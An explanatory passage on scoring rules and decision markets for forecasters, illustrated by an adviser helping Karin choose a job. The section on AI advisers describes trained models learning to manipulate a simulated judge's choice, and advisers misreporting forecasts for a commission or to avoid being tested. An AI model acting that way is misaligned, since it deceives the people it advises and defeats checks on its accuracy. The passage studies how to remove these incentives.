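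*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes another way to avoid the lottery: scoring forecasts of proxies, which are things the judge can observe whichever option she takes. The adviser might have to forecast how many of the engineering firm's other recruits would still be there after two years. It would be scored on that forecast even if it talked Karin out of job B. But a firm can keep its staff and still be wrong for Karin, so these forecasts are useful only as far as the proxy tracks what she cares about.

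Hudson's own proposal uses two forecasters and pays each for how much more accurate it is than the other on the option the judge takes. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the judge towards a predictable option, because that helps both equally. Suppose both believe that A has a 50% chance of success and B 10%, and the judge goes by the more hopeful forecast for each option. If only one forecaster reports 5% for A, the judge still takes A, and that forecaster's expected penalty is 0.20 higher than the other's. If both report 5%, the judge takes B and they tie, but either could have expected to win by reporting 50% for A.

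Hudson proved that the judge ends up with the best option without a lottery. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, so it doesn't rule out a bad choice when they make the same mistake. The forecasters also have only a weak reason to be accurate about rejected options. A very bad forecast for one of these could give the rival an advantage, but a moderately wrong one may bring no penalty.

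### Using these rules with AI advisers

These results matter to AI developers because they often train models on outcomes that depend on what the model recommended. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the scaled scores to learning agents that advise on a repeated choice. Each agent revises the previous agent's forecast, and the principal then draws an action at random, with probabilities based on the final forecast. An occasional huge penalty is less of a problem for a program than for a person, but rare trials make training slow. If B has a 0.1% chance of being chosen, the developer has to run about 1,000 decisions for each test of a forecast about B.

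Hudson trained small models to predict the results of eight possible actions, one of which a simulated judge then took. Ordinary accuracy training made the models better at predicting the results of the action the judge took, but their accuracy across all eight rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the judge's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising. This scoring also removed much of the manipulation from models that had already learned it. Hudson deliberately let the training method take account of how forecasts changed the judge's choice, so the experiment shows how the incentive to influence that choice affects a model, not how often commercial training creates it.

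All these schemes become less reliable if the adviser gains from the decision itself, for example through a commission from the insurer. In the example with the 90% and 10% lottery, the adviser can reverse the judge's preference by reporting 29% for A and 31% for B. This raises the chance of B from 10% to 90% and adds only about 0.09 points to the adviser's expected penalty. If each penalty point costs the adviser £100, it gains by lying whenever the commission on B is above about £11. The judge could raise the penalties, but she would need to know roughly how large the commission was.

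Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, suggests compensating advisers for what they lose when the judge takes an option they like less. This too requires knowing what they stand to gain, and his model covers only events that the decision doesn't affect. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) warns that the lottery can't be used as a fix when the stake is intrinsic to the agent. Judges can also give an adviser a stake. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyses a principal who pays for accuracy and also uses the report to decide what to approve. The approval rule that would serve the principal best removes the incentive to be honest.

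### What a lottery could tell Karin

Suppose the company asked 1,000 undecided clients to let a random draw decide which job they take, with a 10% chance of the one the adviser rated lower. About 100 would take that job. If the adviser had forecast that 10% of them would do well and 40 of them did, its forecasts for such jobs would clearly be too low. The choice must be random because people who ignore advice on their own may know something about themselves that the adviser does not.

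This check would catch an adviser that had learned to send everyone to large insurers, while rerunning the simulator with and without its recommendation would not. The adviser would have to commit to a number before the draw. A film of someone looking unhappy at a desk is too imprecise to score.

The company would struggle to find volunteers, and it could reasonably limit the draw to jobs that a client was willing to accept. But the adviser could then prevent its forecast about job B from ever being tested by making the job sound so bad that Karin refuses to include it. A second forecaster with a reason to contradict the adviser would make this harder.

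Other judges could not hold a lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) names construction projects and loans as decisions where having to randomize is a serious obstacle. A lender might still be able to approve a few applicants it expects to default, but a city can't build a bridge its engineers advise against just to score their forecasts. Trying an option is usually unacceptable when the forecast is bad and a mistake would be irreversible, so the most alarming forecasts often can't be checked.

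Karin made her choice two years ago, so the lottery cannot now assign her to the engineering firm. Records from the lottery could correct the adviser's estimate of how often people like her do well in jobs like B, but they could not show whether she would have done well herself.
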